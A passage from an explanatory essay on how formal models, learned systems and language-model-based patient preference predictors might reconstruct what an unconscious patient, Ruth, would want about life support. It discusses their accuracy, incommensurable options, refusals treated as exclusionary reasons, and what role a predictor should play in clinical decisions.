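Ruth's case could belong to either the third row or the sixth. The rows are too small to compare reliably, and even the overall 75% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. It is also unclear how well a program would have done by recommending treatment every time. The figure measures agreement with ethicists rather than accuracy in predicting patients' preferences. In their technical paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (2022), Hein, Meier and colleagues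 say that METHAD's model approximates the answers of their own ethicists fairly well, but ethicists might be wrong about what a particular patient wanted.

METHAD's output in favour of treatment was at first 0.3 to 0.6 too high for patients who had full capacity and refused a very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. In most of the training cases, patients wanted the treatments that had large benefits and few risks, so there were few examples of autonomy outweighing a large benefit. The team added more variants in which autonomy decided the case. This shows a drawback of learning everything from examples, since a programmer could have written "do not treat a patient with capacity who refuses" as a single rule.

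Meier and colleagues say that METHAD would need hundreds more cases, that its 20 questions may miss something important, and that it can only advise for or against a treatment. They do not intend anyone to use it unsupervised in the foreseeable future, and suggest teaching and informal guidance as possible uses.

Meier (2026) compares METHAD with chatbots in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*. He does not score them against each other, because METHAD takes and returns numbers while chatbots take and return text. His main example is a test in which other researchers asked ChatGPT about a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section that she and her baby needed. ChatGPT discussed all four of Beauchamp and Childress's principles but, according to Meier, confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. He also says its answer implied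 that overriding a refusal is ethically the same whether the refusal endangers only the patient or also her baby. Both METHAD and ChatGPT had difficulty with refusals by patients who have capacity.

One scenario from 2023 is weak evidence, and Meier, who helped to build METHAD, accepts that newer models may not have the same fault. He also says that many chatbots avoid recommending a course of action. But the four models in Basu's study did give scores when instructed to, so whether a model avoids this seems to depend partly on how people set it up.

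His point about inspection is stronger. A chatbot can give reasons for its answer, but they may not be what produced it. METHAD gives no reasons in words, but an ethicist can inspect all 54 weights, check whether autonomy moves the output in the expected direction, and follow the values step by step for a single patient. Ruth's daughter would probably learn more by changing one input, such as how well the directive fits, and seeing when the recommendation changes.

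### Rules with exceptions

Ruth's sentence already has the form of a rule. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, it becomes a conditional obligation:

O(withhold life support | Ruth will not recover)

The part after the bar is the condition, and the part before it is what her doctors ought to do if the condition holds. In ordinary logic such a rule would apply without exception whenever its condition was true. But Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, treat ethical rules as defaults, which hold unless something in the case defeats them. They recommend programming languages that can express this, such as answer set programming. In a simplified version of that notation, a programmer could write:

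withhold ← will not recover, **not** exception

exception ← could know her family

The arrow means "if". Here, "not" means that the program assumes there is no exception unless it can derive one. If a doctor enters that Ruth could survive and know her family, the second line creates an exception and the first no longer calls for withholding treatment. If nobody enters anything on the subject, the program assumes there is no exception and withholds treatment. A missing note could therefore decide the case, and a careful programmer would write the rule so that the program asked the doctors about any gap in the record.

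The exception only removes the obligation to withhold life support. It does not create an obligation to continue, which takes a second rule:

1. If Ruth will not recover, withhold life support.
2. If life support could return Ruth to a life with her family, continue it.

If "recover" means living independently, both conditions are true and the rules conflict. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, illustrate this kind of conflict with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, so it is equally defensible to conclude that Nixon was a pacifist or that he was not. Someone using the most cautious method of reasoning would accept neither conclusion. Ruth's doctors have to choose, because the ventilator must be either on or off.

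A priority order resolves the conflict between the rules. The program recommends stopping if rule 1 ranks above rule 2, and continuing if rule 2 ranks higher. The usual order of the standards for surrogates, which puts the patient's own instructions first, would rank rule 1 higher.

Adding an exception and changing the priority can lead to the same treatment, but they imply different things about what Ruth refused. A programmer who adds the exception is saying that she never refused life support in a case like this, while one who puts rule 2 on top is saying that she did refuse it but that something else matters more. People who think a directive is a decision could accept the exception if it was a fair reading of her sentence, but they would object to the change in priority.

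Programs can also learn priorities from cases. MedEthEx, an early system by Anderson and colleagues, handles one dilemma, in which a patient with capacity has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each action for how far it satisfies or violates three duties. The scores for preventing harm and for doing good run from −2 to +2. For autonomy, accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker thinks the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not, while trying again scores −1.

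MedEthEx learns from training cases when one action "supersedes" another. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for harm and +2 for autonomy, and ethicists judged it right.

Liao and colleagues show the form that a learned principle takes in later systems of this kind. It is a list of alternative conditions, each of which sets minimum differences between the two actions' scores. One condition might be that the first action is at least three points better for autonomy, however much worse it is for harm. Accepting the antibiotic refusal would meet it, since 2 − (−1) = 3. A fixed weight for each duty would instead set one rate of exchange between autonomy and harm, and Anderson and colleagues thought such weights could not capture how the duties are related. (Dyoub and colleagues describe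 MedEthEx as adding up weighted scores, which does not fit its makers' account.)

MedEthEx learned a principle from four training cases, plus the same four with the actions swapped, and that principle covered the rest of the 18 possible cases. However, 18 is a small number, and the team's own ethicist helped determine the right answers, along with the work of Buchanan and Brock. MedEthEx could not be used for Ruth, because it covers only patients who can refuse treatment now. A version for her would need a duty to follow past decisions. It would also need cases on which ethicists agree, because Anderson and colleagues say that the system can learn only as far as the experts agree. The dispute over Margo suggests that they would often disagree.

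Writing rules takes a lot of work because someone has to state each one, think of the exceptions and enter the facts of the case, even if the program learns the priorities. But people can then see exactly which rule produced a recommendation and which exception would have blocked it, and they can test the rules before using them. Dyoub and colleagues describe a project that tested several ethical codes in this way for two robots, one caring for a patient on life support and the other for a patient who needed expensive pain medication. A theorem-proving program worked out what each code implied. Under the harshest code, the robots would end the first patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people and delay the second patient's medication, while under the most benevolent code they would do neither.

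### Arguments ranked by value

A priority order shows which rule wins but not why it should. Value-based argumentation attaches a value to each argument and settles conflicts by ranking the values. It builds on a simpler system, described by Liao and colleagues, in which arguments attack one another. A set of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. In the value-based version, an attack fails if the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value than the attacker does.

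Three arguments are enough to show how this works for Ruth:

- **A:** Stop the ventilator, because she refused life support if she would not recover. (Value: control over her own treatment.)
- **B:** Continue, because she may live and know her family. (Value: family.)
- **C:** Continuing will probably mean more time on machines and then death. (Value: comfort.)

A and B attack each other, and C attacks B.

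| Order of values, highest first | Attacks that succeed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Control, family, comfort | A on B | Stop |
| Family, control, comfort | B on A | Continue |
| Comfort, family, control | C on B, B on A | Stop |

The first two orders give opposite recommendations although the facts are the same. In the second, C is still accepted because nothing attacks it. Anyone who accepts that order accepts that Ruth will probably die on machines and thinks the chance of more time with her family is worth it. The third order may be surprising because Ruth's refusal prevails even though control ranks last. B would defeat A, but C defeats B.

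With these arguments, the recommendation is to continue only if family ranks above both other values. Without argument C, family would have to outrank only control. Whoever lists the arguments therefore influences the result before anyone ranks the values.

A ranking of values cannot settle arguments about facts. Suppose the daughter says that her mother used "recover" to mean knowing her family, and so never refused life support in a case like this. If the doctors accept that, A fails under every ranking, and the decision depends on whether family ranks above comfort.

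A ranking also leaves out how much of each value is enough. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, instead use weights as minimum standards, without attacks between arguments. A person gives each value a weight and scores a possible state of affairs on each value. The state is acceptable only if none of its scores is below the weight for that value. Suppose Ruth had set family at 2 and independence at 1, and survival with full-time care scored 3 for family and 0 for independence. That outcome would be unacceptable, because a high score for family cannot make up for a low one for independence. If she had set independence at 0, it would be acceptable. A state cannot fail on a value whose score nobody can determine, so the less Ruth's doctors knew about her, the more outcomes would count as acceptable.

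In value-based argumentation, people must write the arguments, decide which attack which, and say what value each promotes. The patient could rank the values herself, or a program might infer her ranking from her choices. Liao and colleagues say that earlier work on value-based reasoning had not considered how to learn preferences from cases. They combine formal arguments with a principle learned from ethicists' judgments to guide a robot that assists an elderly person. The robot chooses among six actions, such as reminding her to take her medication or notifying an overseer. To explain its choice, the system can show which arguments it accepted or rejected and the assumptions behind them.

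Such a record could become hard to follow as the number of arguments grows. According to Dyoub and colleagues, the computer scientist Marek Sergot reworked one published example, a dilemma about a group of people with diabetes, as rules with exceptions. They report that he thought the argument version worked poorly and would not scale. With only three arguments, though, Ruth's daughter could look at the table and say which order sounds most like her mother. She would probably find that easier than judging whether survival would be 2.33 times as good for Ruth as dying on machines would be bad.

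## What do formal representations leave out, and can it be restored?

According to the expected-utility calculation, Ruth should be treated if surviving with full-time care would be more than 2.33 times as good for her as dying after weeks on machines would be bad. She may never have had such a ratio in mind. She could have known all the facts, thought hard about both options and still found neither better.

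### When neither option is better

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the usual test for this, the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone had asked Ruth, while she had capacity, to compare comfort care with a ventilator that offered a 30% chance of surviving into full-time care:

1. She doesn't prefer the ventilator to comfort care, or comfort care to the ventilator.
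2. She would prefer a ventilator with a 32% chance of survival to one with a 30% chance.
3. If comfort care and the 30% ventilator were equally good for her, the 32% ventilator would have to be better than comfort care.
4. But she doesn't prefer the 32% ventilator to comfort care either.
5. So the original options were not equally good. They were incommensurable.

The argument is a problem for any method that puts every option on one scale, including expected utility, JEREMY and METHAD. These methods assume what decision theorists call completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. In Ruth's calculation, the options tie at exactly one ratio, and the slightest improvement breaks the tie. Rules and rankings of values can leave two options unranked, but a program that uses them must still rank the options somehow before it can recommend one.

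Ruth may have a preference she hasn't discovered. Some philosophers think this is true of all such cases, but Wang calls that a minority view. His main example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two experimental studies as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

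Wang also argues that choices alone cannot reveal incommensurability. If someone books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona, the booking looks the same whether she already preferred Lisbon, picked arbitrarily between incommensurable cities, or started with no preference and formed one by thinking about it.

Asking repeatedly doesn't help much, because if Ruth chose the ventilator half the time, she could be indifferent, unsure or unable to rank the options. A small improvement to one option should lead an indifferent person to choose it, but it might not sway someone who is unsure what full-time care would be like. This difference would also be hard to detect with a model that uses the logistic formula. If the options had equal scores and Ruth valued survival at 5, two extra percentage points of survival would add 0.1 to the ventilator's score and raise the predicted probability from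 50% to about 52.5%. With a standard statistical test, a researcher would need roughly 3,100 of her answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

Forcing people to choose makes the data worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who judges options by two separate scores and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies a little each time. Suppose Ruth gives the ventilator 6 for family and 1 for comfort, and gives comfort care 1 for family and 5 for comfort. With a weight of 0.5 on family, the ventilator wins by 3.5 to 3, but with a weight of 0.4, comfort care wins by 3.4 to 3. Her scores have not changed, but a system that assumes she judges each option by a single score will treat the reversal as an error. This mistake can affect who gets to decide.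 Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in their model, letting a person decide is never the best option for a system that is certain what she wants and treats her choices as erratic.

Wang's claim is convincing for choices, but people can also explain their thinking. A doctor could have asked Ruth whether more information would help, and whether slightly better odds would settle the matter. Wang doubts that surveys could collect such answers from a whole population, because people must think carefully to tell whether they are unable to rank two options or are unsure. That is a serious obstacle for a PPP, which needs many respondents, but less of one for a patient talking to her doctor.

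### Systems that can decline to rank

One repair is to replace the single ratio with a set of acceptable ones. Suppose Ruth had said that any ratio from 2 to 3 would be a reasonable way to weigh survival against a death on machines. The program would then make a recommendation only if every ratio in that range led to the same one.

| Chance of survival | Ratio above which the ventilator is better | Result for ratios from 2 to 3 |
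|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.00 | Comfort care |
| 30% | 2.33 | No ranking |
| 32% | 2.13 | No ranking |
| 40% | 1.50 | Ventilator |

This passes the small-improvement test, since going from 30% to 32% changes nothing. Wang suggests a similar design for AI agents, with several sets of weights and a unanimity rule, but has not tested it. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury in which each member holds one permissible ranking. The range means that no ratio within it is more correct than another, not that Ruth has an undiscovered true ratio between 2 and 3.

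Someone still has to choose the range, and its ends are as exact as the number it replaced. The program recommends comfort care when the chance of survival is just below 25% and gives no ranking when it is just above. Ruth would probably have found that boundary as artificial as 2.33.

Another repair, vector-valued utility, gives each option a list of separate scores. Under the strictest rule, one option ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This produces a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked. It avoids weighing family against comfort, but it leaves far too many pairs unranked. A treatment that was certain to restore Ruth's health but required one injection would not rank above comfort care without the injection, because comfort care would score slightly better on comfort. Wang makes the same point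 with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A set of acceptable weights handles these cases better because all of the weights would favour the cure.

In the model by Benavoli and colleagues, the system takes no action when it gives no ranking. But if a hospital takes no action, Ruth's ventilator keeps running, so one of the two incommensurable options takes effect by default. A designer who adopts partial orders must therefore also say what staff should do when the system gives no ranking.

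Wang considers handing the choice to a human, picking at random, or building an agent that can resolve it. A coin toss seems fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student. Wang uses "resolving" to mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation. The student would do this if deliberation led him to prefer joining the fight and made him a somewhat different person. Wang argues that no current technology lets an AI agent revise its own aims in this way, and is unsure whether anyone should build an agent that could. Such an agent would be little help to Ruth anyway, because it could form its own preference about her ventilator but not the one that only Ruth could have formed.

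### Did she dislike treatment or fear hospitals?

Suppose Ruth avoided hospitals for 20 years and is now unconscious in intensive care. She may have disliked medical treatment and accepted the risk of a shorter life, or she may have wanted treatment but been too frightened to go. Both explanations fit everything she did, but only the second suggests that she would want treatment now that fear no longer keeps her away.

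Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two components. R is a reward function, which represents what she values, and p is a "planner", which represents how she turns values into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation:

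p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the values R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any values, some planner would produce that policy from those values. The table applies this to Ruth.

| What she values | How she decides | What she did | What her values favour now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being left alone by doctors | She acts on her values | Avoided hospitals | Stopping the ventilator |
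| Living longer | Fear keeps her away | Avoided hospitals | Continuing |
| Living longer | She always does the opposite of what she values | Avoided hospitals | Continuing |
| Nothing | She avoids hospitals whatever she values | Avoided hospitals | Neither |

More observation cannot settle the matter, because the proof assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. In any reasonable programming language, absurd explanations like the one in the last row are among the shortest, since they need little more than a description of what the person did.

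Reversing an explanation hardly lengthens it. Let −R be the opposite values, and let −p be a planner that does with any values what p would do with their opposites. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so a woman who sensibly pursues her values and a woman who perversely works against the opposite values behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove it, that the sensible explanation will usually be longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each fear and bias is.

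This affects every system that infers values from behaviour, including a P4 trained on records of past treatment. It also affects the logistic formula, a version of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality. In that model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks what she values. Reversing the signs of both β and U gives the same probabilities. Developers reasonably assume that β is positive, but that assumption does not come from the data. They also assume that mistakes are random. A fear that keeps someone away from hospitals for 20 years is not random, so the model would record it as a strong dislike of treatment.

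The proof is less alarming than it seems, because nobody would believe the last two rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge one another's irrationality. They conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that don't come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and think AI systems need them too. But the assumptions that rule out the last two rows are not enough to choose between the first two, which both describe ordinary people.

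Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more specific assumption, resource rationality, which they say may avoid the problem. It treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time, attention and memory, and gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. This would help with a patient who skipped appointments because she was busy. It is less clear that it would help with Ruth, because someone can think about a hospital visit for weeks and be more frightened at the end.

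The easiest way to restore what is missing is to ask the person. If Ruth had told her daughter "I know I should go, but I can't face it", most people would accept the second row. Her statement is also behaviour, so an observer still has to assume that she usually means what she says. That assumption can be wrong, because people invent respectable reasons for what they do, but it is much safer than assuming that everything she did shows what she valued. A developer who adopts either assumption should tell the hospital which one, because no test against her past choices could show that it was wrong.

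### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose Ruth and another patient, Helen, both rank comfort care above living with full-time care. Ruth hates the idea of strangers washing her. Helen fears that paying for her care would use up her children's savings. A form that recorded only the ranking would be identical for both. If Ruth's daughter then offered to do the washing herself, Ruth might change her mind and Helen might not. If an insurer agreed to pay for the care, Helen might change her mind instead.

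Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it expresses only that one option is better than another. Values such as health or beauty are "thick", meaning they describe as well as evaluate. Dignity is also thick, since calling a way of dying undignified describes it as well as judging it bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from such values, so a system that stores only the preferences will have trouble extending them to new situations in ways the person would endorse.

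This objection applies most directly to a PPP trained on survey answers, and to the number *s* in Ruth's calculation. METHAD has a slider for weighing length of life against quality of life, but none for what she would count as quality. Value-based argumentation does better because it labels each argument with a value. But the label "dignity" doesn't show whether Ruth would mind if her daughter fed her.

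A developer could add dignity as another score in the utility function, but somebody has to calculate that score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that applying a thick concept can take a lot of reasoning. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action advances it. One would need to know who was washing Ruth, how, and what it meant to her to judge whether it would offend her dignity.

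In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They decided to check whether papers defined values only after a first reading showed how few did.

Their sample probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences. They searched for papers that cited at least one of four well-known works, all closely associated with training AI on human feedback, so many of the papers were likely to use preferences. This doesn't as easily explain why papers about "value alignment" would leave values undefined. The papers date from 2016 to 2024 and concern AI in general, so they show little about medical systems, whose designers have often discussed values at length. But a P4 built on a language model would inherit whatever that model's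 developers had assumed about values.

To fix this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three steps: evaluate, commensurate, decide. First, a separate procedure for each value evaluates the options. The second step combines these evaluations where the person would be willing to trade one value against another, and leaves gaps where she would not. The third step chooses an action. For Ruth, the first step might rate care by strangers as bad for her dignity and seeing her grandchildren as good for family. The second might be unable to combine the two, and a doctor could see where the ranking stopped. But someone would have to build a procedure for each of her values from what little she said about them.

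### Can a language model keep the meaning?

Free text preserves information that a ranking loses, such as a person's reasons. Ruth's letters might explain why she dreaded being washed, and a language model can connect that passage with a question about home care even if no one has defined dignity. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought language models might have learned the approximate meaning of many evaluative words, but that on their own they would be poor models of people because they had trouble combining concepts. Newer models may be better at combining concepts.

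Making a model more skilled with words would not reveal how it weighed Ruth's values. Wang says it is hard to interpret what happens inside a language model as weighing anything. Developers also make some of the trade-offs during training, before the model has read anything about Ruth. In Basu's study, models marked a patient's values as acknowledged even when their recommendations barely changed.

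Wang goes further and says that current AI agents cannot identify incommensurable options. This follows from how agents that maximise a single score work, but the argument is weaker for language models. Wang says that no study has shown language models identifying such options and that their behaviour could not clearly show it. If so, their behaviour could not clearly show that they fail to identify them either.

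Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would combine the two approaches by putting a language model's knowledge of words inside a more structured model of how people decide. The language model could estimate from Ruth's letters how each option would affect her dignity, and a formula that her daughter could check would then weigh those effects. But the formula needs numbers. When the language model reduces three paragraphs about being washed to "dignity: 2", most of their meaning is lost again, and the daughter cannot see why the score is 2.

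Any method a hospital uses to turn words into a decision will lose information, but a designer can control whether people see this happen. If a system showed the daughter the paragraphs, the score and the recommendation, she could object that her mother was complaining about one particular nurse. Reading all three would take her longer than reading the recommendation alone, and she might still disagree with the doctors about what the paragraphs meant.

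### A refusal is not one weight among several

When a patient with capacity refuses a blood transfusion, many formal systems would represent her refusal as a large negative number, although no expected benefit entitles her surgeon to override it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described such cases differently, using "exclusionary reasons", which Areias (2022), in *Getting Exclusionary Reasons Right*, defines as second-order reasons to refrain from acting for some other reasons. Raz used them to explain the authority of law, and Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, discusses their role in explaining how duties differ from ordinary reasons.

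On this account, the benefit of the transfusion is an ordinary reason to give it. The refusal is a reason not to give it, and also a reason for the surgeon not to act on the benefit. The benefit then plays no part in his decision, even though the refusal does not reduce it.

Suppose a program scores a patient's refusal of a transfusion at −10 and the benefit at +8, so it advises against the transfusion. If a better treatment then raises the benefit to +11, the program advises overriding her, although nothing about her refusal has changed. METHAD had a similar fault at first, favouring treatment too strongly when patients had refused something very beneficial.

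Setting the weight to −1,000 prevents this but causes another error. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a relative forged the refusal. The program multiplies −1,000 by the remaining 5%, gets −50, and still advises against a treatment worth +11. A refusal bars the surgeon from acting on the medical benefit, but he can still ask whether it is genuine. A single weight large enough to override the benefit also overrides the doubt about whether the refusal is genuine.

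### Priority rules

Benavoli and colleagues encounter a similar problem with a person's command that an AI system shut down. They first give obedience a fixed bonus. The bonus has to exceed everything the system could gain by disobeying, so it must grow as the system takes on more tasks. An infinite bonus would be large enough, but then all obedient options would have the same infinite score and the system could not choose between them.

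They solve this with a lexicographic order, in which the system compares options by obedience first and uses other scores only to break ties. The "non-Archimedean" in their title refers to scales like this, on which no amount of one thing can make up for another. If Ruth's refusal is valid and covers her situation, the program would discard every option that includes the ventilator, however large its medical benefit, and then choose between the remaining kinds of care by how comfortable they would make her.

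Strict priority works badly with uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might never drive, because any trip has some chance of killing someone. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Ruth's sentence was a refusal that covers her present condition. Keeping her on the ventilator then has a 5% chance of violating a refusal, and stopping it has none. A program that compares those chances first would stop the ventilator, even if the chance were only 1%.

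A designer can prevent this with a threshold, for example by applying the priority rule only if the refusal is more likely than not to cover the case. Choosing the threshold means weighing one kind of mistake against the other, and the priority rule was supposed to avoid such weighing. But the weighing is now about whether Ruth refused rather than whether to obey her, which is an improvement.

Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown command suits strict priority because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. A conscious patient's "no" can be just as clear, but Ruth's sentence is harder to interpret. If her doctors misread it and stop the ventilator, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

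Priorities can also depend on the circumstances. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes two systems of default rules, one in which the order of the rules is the same in every context and another in which reasons themselves determine the order. A programmer could use the second kind to rank a patient's refusal above medical benefit only if she had capacity when she refused and had not withdrawn her refusal.

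### Removing a reason

Under a priority rule, medical benefit still counts as a reason, but a higher-priority reason overrides it. Logic can also represent removing medical benefit from consideration. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) treats an exclusionary reason as an "undercutting defeater", which breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion. In an example it adapts from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, the fact that a man named Petersen is Swedish is a reason to think he is not a Roman Catholic. Learning that his parents emigrated from Austria makes his being Swedish a poor reason for thinking this, but does not prove that he is a Catholic.

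For a refusal, a programmer could write:

treat ← treatment would help, **not** validly refused

If the patient has validly refused, the rule no longer gives any support for treatment, however much the treatment would help.

This can lead to different care from a priority rule. Suppose Ruth had validly refused a ventilator, and her doctors could instead use a tight mask that pushes air into her lungs. The mask is not a ventilator in the sense she meant, so a priority rule would allow it and might favor it because it could keep her alive longer. If her refusal also barred doctors from acting in order to prolong her life, they could use the mask to relieve breathlessness but not to keep her alive longer. The programmer has to know how much the refusal excludes, and few patients specify this.

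Philosophers dispute Raz's account. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* argues that weightier reasons, including those a directive excludes, can override even a legitimate directive, and that no general rule settles such conflicts. If that also held for patients' refusals, a very large weight might represent them more accurately than an absolute bar. But the paper concerns authoritative directives in general, and medical law gives a competent refusal unusually firm protection. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that exclusion has at most a limited role, because ordinary reasons can also outweigh or disable one another. In a program, disabling the medical reason would look much like excluding it, since the rule above could implement either.

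Neither kind of rule can decide whether "validly refused" is true. Someone has to judge whether Ruth had capacity eight years ago, what she meant by "recover" and whether her condition matches the one she described. Even if a rule forbids a doctor to act on the benefit of treatment, he could let it influence that judgment by reading her sentence narrowly because he thinks she might live. The German intensive care doctors who set aside half of their patients' directives did so by finding that the stated conditions were not met. The benefit of treatment could also influence how a language model interprets the sentence if the same model recommends treatment.

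A hospital could reduce this risk by having someone record what the sentence most likely meant, with the evidence for that reading, before anyone discusses which reading would keep her alive. The doctors would then supply the prognosis separately. This would take time and might be impossible in an emergency. It would still require judgment, since two careful readers could disagree about what "recover" meant.

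### What better notation could fix

Several of these faults come from the design of particular programs and are not required by the mathematics. A developer could give Ruth a set of weights instead of a single ratio, use a partial order that shows the gaps in her preferences, and write a rule that lets her refusal remove a reason instead of adding the refusal to a sum. These methods already exist, although developers have tested few of them on decisions for incapacitated patients. Developers could also keep Ruth's own words attached to any score that a program derives from them.

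Other gaps would remain even with an ideal notation and a complete record of Ruth's behaviour. Nobody could infer from what she did whether she disliked treatment or feared hospitals without assuming something about how she made decisions. A rule also cannot establish by itself that her refusal applies. A programmer could add rules about when refusals apply, but someone would still have to judge whether those rules fitted her case.

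Better programs could preserve much more of the meaning of Ruth's values, but only if she expressed it while she could. If she never came to prefer one option to the other, there is no preference to recover, and whoever decides about the ventilator will be making a choice that she had not made.

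## What part should a predictor play in the decision?

In October 2025 Ahmad, of the University of Washington and Harborview Medical Center, wrote that AI surrogates had not yet entered clinical practice because of their ethical and technical limitations. Six months later Earp and colleagues were still building their P4. The debate about a predictor's role in hospitals therefore concerns proposals, and nobody has experience using a predictor with real patients.

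Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI 'heat map' driving Mayo's palliative care expansion* describes a related use of AI. A tool at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota flags patients who may need palliative care, using signs such as pain and caregiver stress. In a randomised trial, timely referrals rose by 44% and readmissions within 60 days fell by 25%. But the tool does not predict what patients want. A mistaken flag may lead to little more than an unnecessary consultation, and the clinic can count referrals and readmissions to see whether the tool works.

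It is less clear what a trial of a preference predictor should measure. Funer and Hempeler mention suggestions to measure whether patients receive care that fits their goals and whether families regret their decisions less. The first is hard to measure because nobody can ask the patient. Researchers could measure the second, but a program whose predictions always matched the surrogate's view might also reduce regret.

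### Advice or default

Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for their PPP. It could be an aid to discussion, a "weak default" that staff follow unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that they follow unless there are compelling reasons to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values.

Suppose a predictor gives an 80% chance that Ruth would refuse the ventilator. In the first role, her daughter hears this along with everything else known about Ruth. With a weak default, the doctors plan to stop the ventilator unless the daughter objects. With a strong default, the daughter has to show that her mother's values favour continuing, and the remark about the cousin may not be enough.

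A weak default could influence decisions more than its name suggests. In the experiment by Halpern and colleagues, boxes already marked on a form changed what many patients chose, and an exhausted relative may be no harder to sway. A hospital should therefore want nearly as much accuracy for a weak default as for a strong one. Ahmad adds that families and clinicians need a way to contest a recommendation, and that appeals should lead to a structured discussion among people, preferably with an ethics committee. If the patient is on a ventilator, treatment would have to continue during the appeal.

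Ahmad also suggests that in traditions where families decide together, as in Confucian ethics, it might be better for a system to help relatives negotiate than to predict a single preference. This would suit a patient who wanted her family to decide, but if she did not, her relatives could agree on a compromise that she would have rejected.

### When the predictor and the surrogate disagree

Supporters and critics of the P4 disagree about whether it must be more accurate than surrogates or only as accurate. The answer depends on its role in the decision. Suppose surrogates correctly predict which of two options a patient would choose for 70% of patients, and the P4's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

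| Predictor's accuracy | How often the two agree | How often they are right when they agree | How often the predictor is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 84% | 50% |
| 80% | 62% | 90% | 63% |
| 90% | 66% | 95% | 79% |

When a predictor that is only as accurate as surrogates agrees with the surrogate, the chance that their shared answer is right rises from 70% to 84%. When they disagree, there is no reason to prefer the predictor's answer to the surrogate's. Such a predictor is therefore accurate enough to offer a second opinion but not to overrule anyone. Even a predictor with 80% accuracy would be wrong in more than a third of the disagreements.

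The real figures would depend on whether the surrogate and the predictor make the same mistakes. Psychiatric News reports that surrogates' own values seem to shape their recommendations, whereas a predictor is more likely to err towards the majority view, so their mistakes may differ. Both might still misjudge the same unusual patients. Starke and colleagues could check this with their Swiss data, which include models' and partners' predictions about the same people.

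The first row also shows that a predictor as accurate as surrogates would contradict 42% of them, and that half of those it contradicted would have been right. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) notes that surrogates who feel sure of the patient's wishes tend to find the decision less of a burden, so a contrary prediction could make it harder for them. The paper cites research in which a third of the relatives who made decisions in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder, rising to nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. A hospital could limit the harm by asking the surrogate for her own view first, and by showing a contrary prediction only when the model is confident.

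### Relatives who disagree and patients who have nobody

A predictor can be less accurate and still be useful as a tie-breaker. In the case that opens the P4 proposal, the husband and parents of a young woman, S, disagree about tube feeding. If they are equally good judges of her wishes, their opposite answers cancel out, and a predictor that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss. This counts against the view that a P4 must clearly outperform surrogates before it can settle disputes between them. But families probably argue most about patients whose wishes are hard to read, and a predictor may do worse with those patients too, so developers would need to measure its accuracy on disputed cases. The relatives would also have to accept the result, and they are more likely to if they agreed to consult the predictor before seeing its answer.

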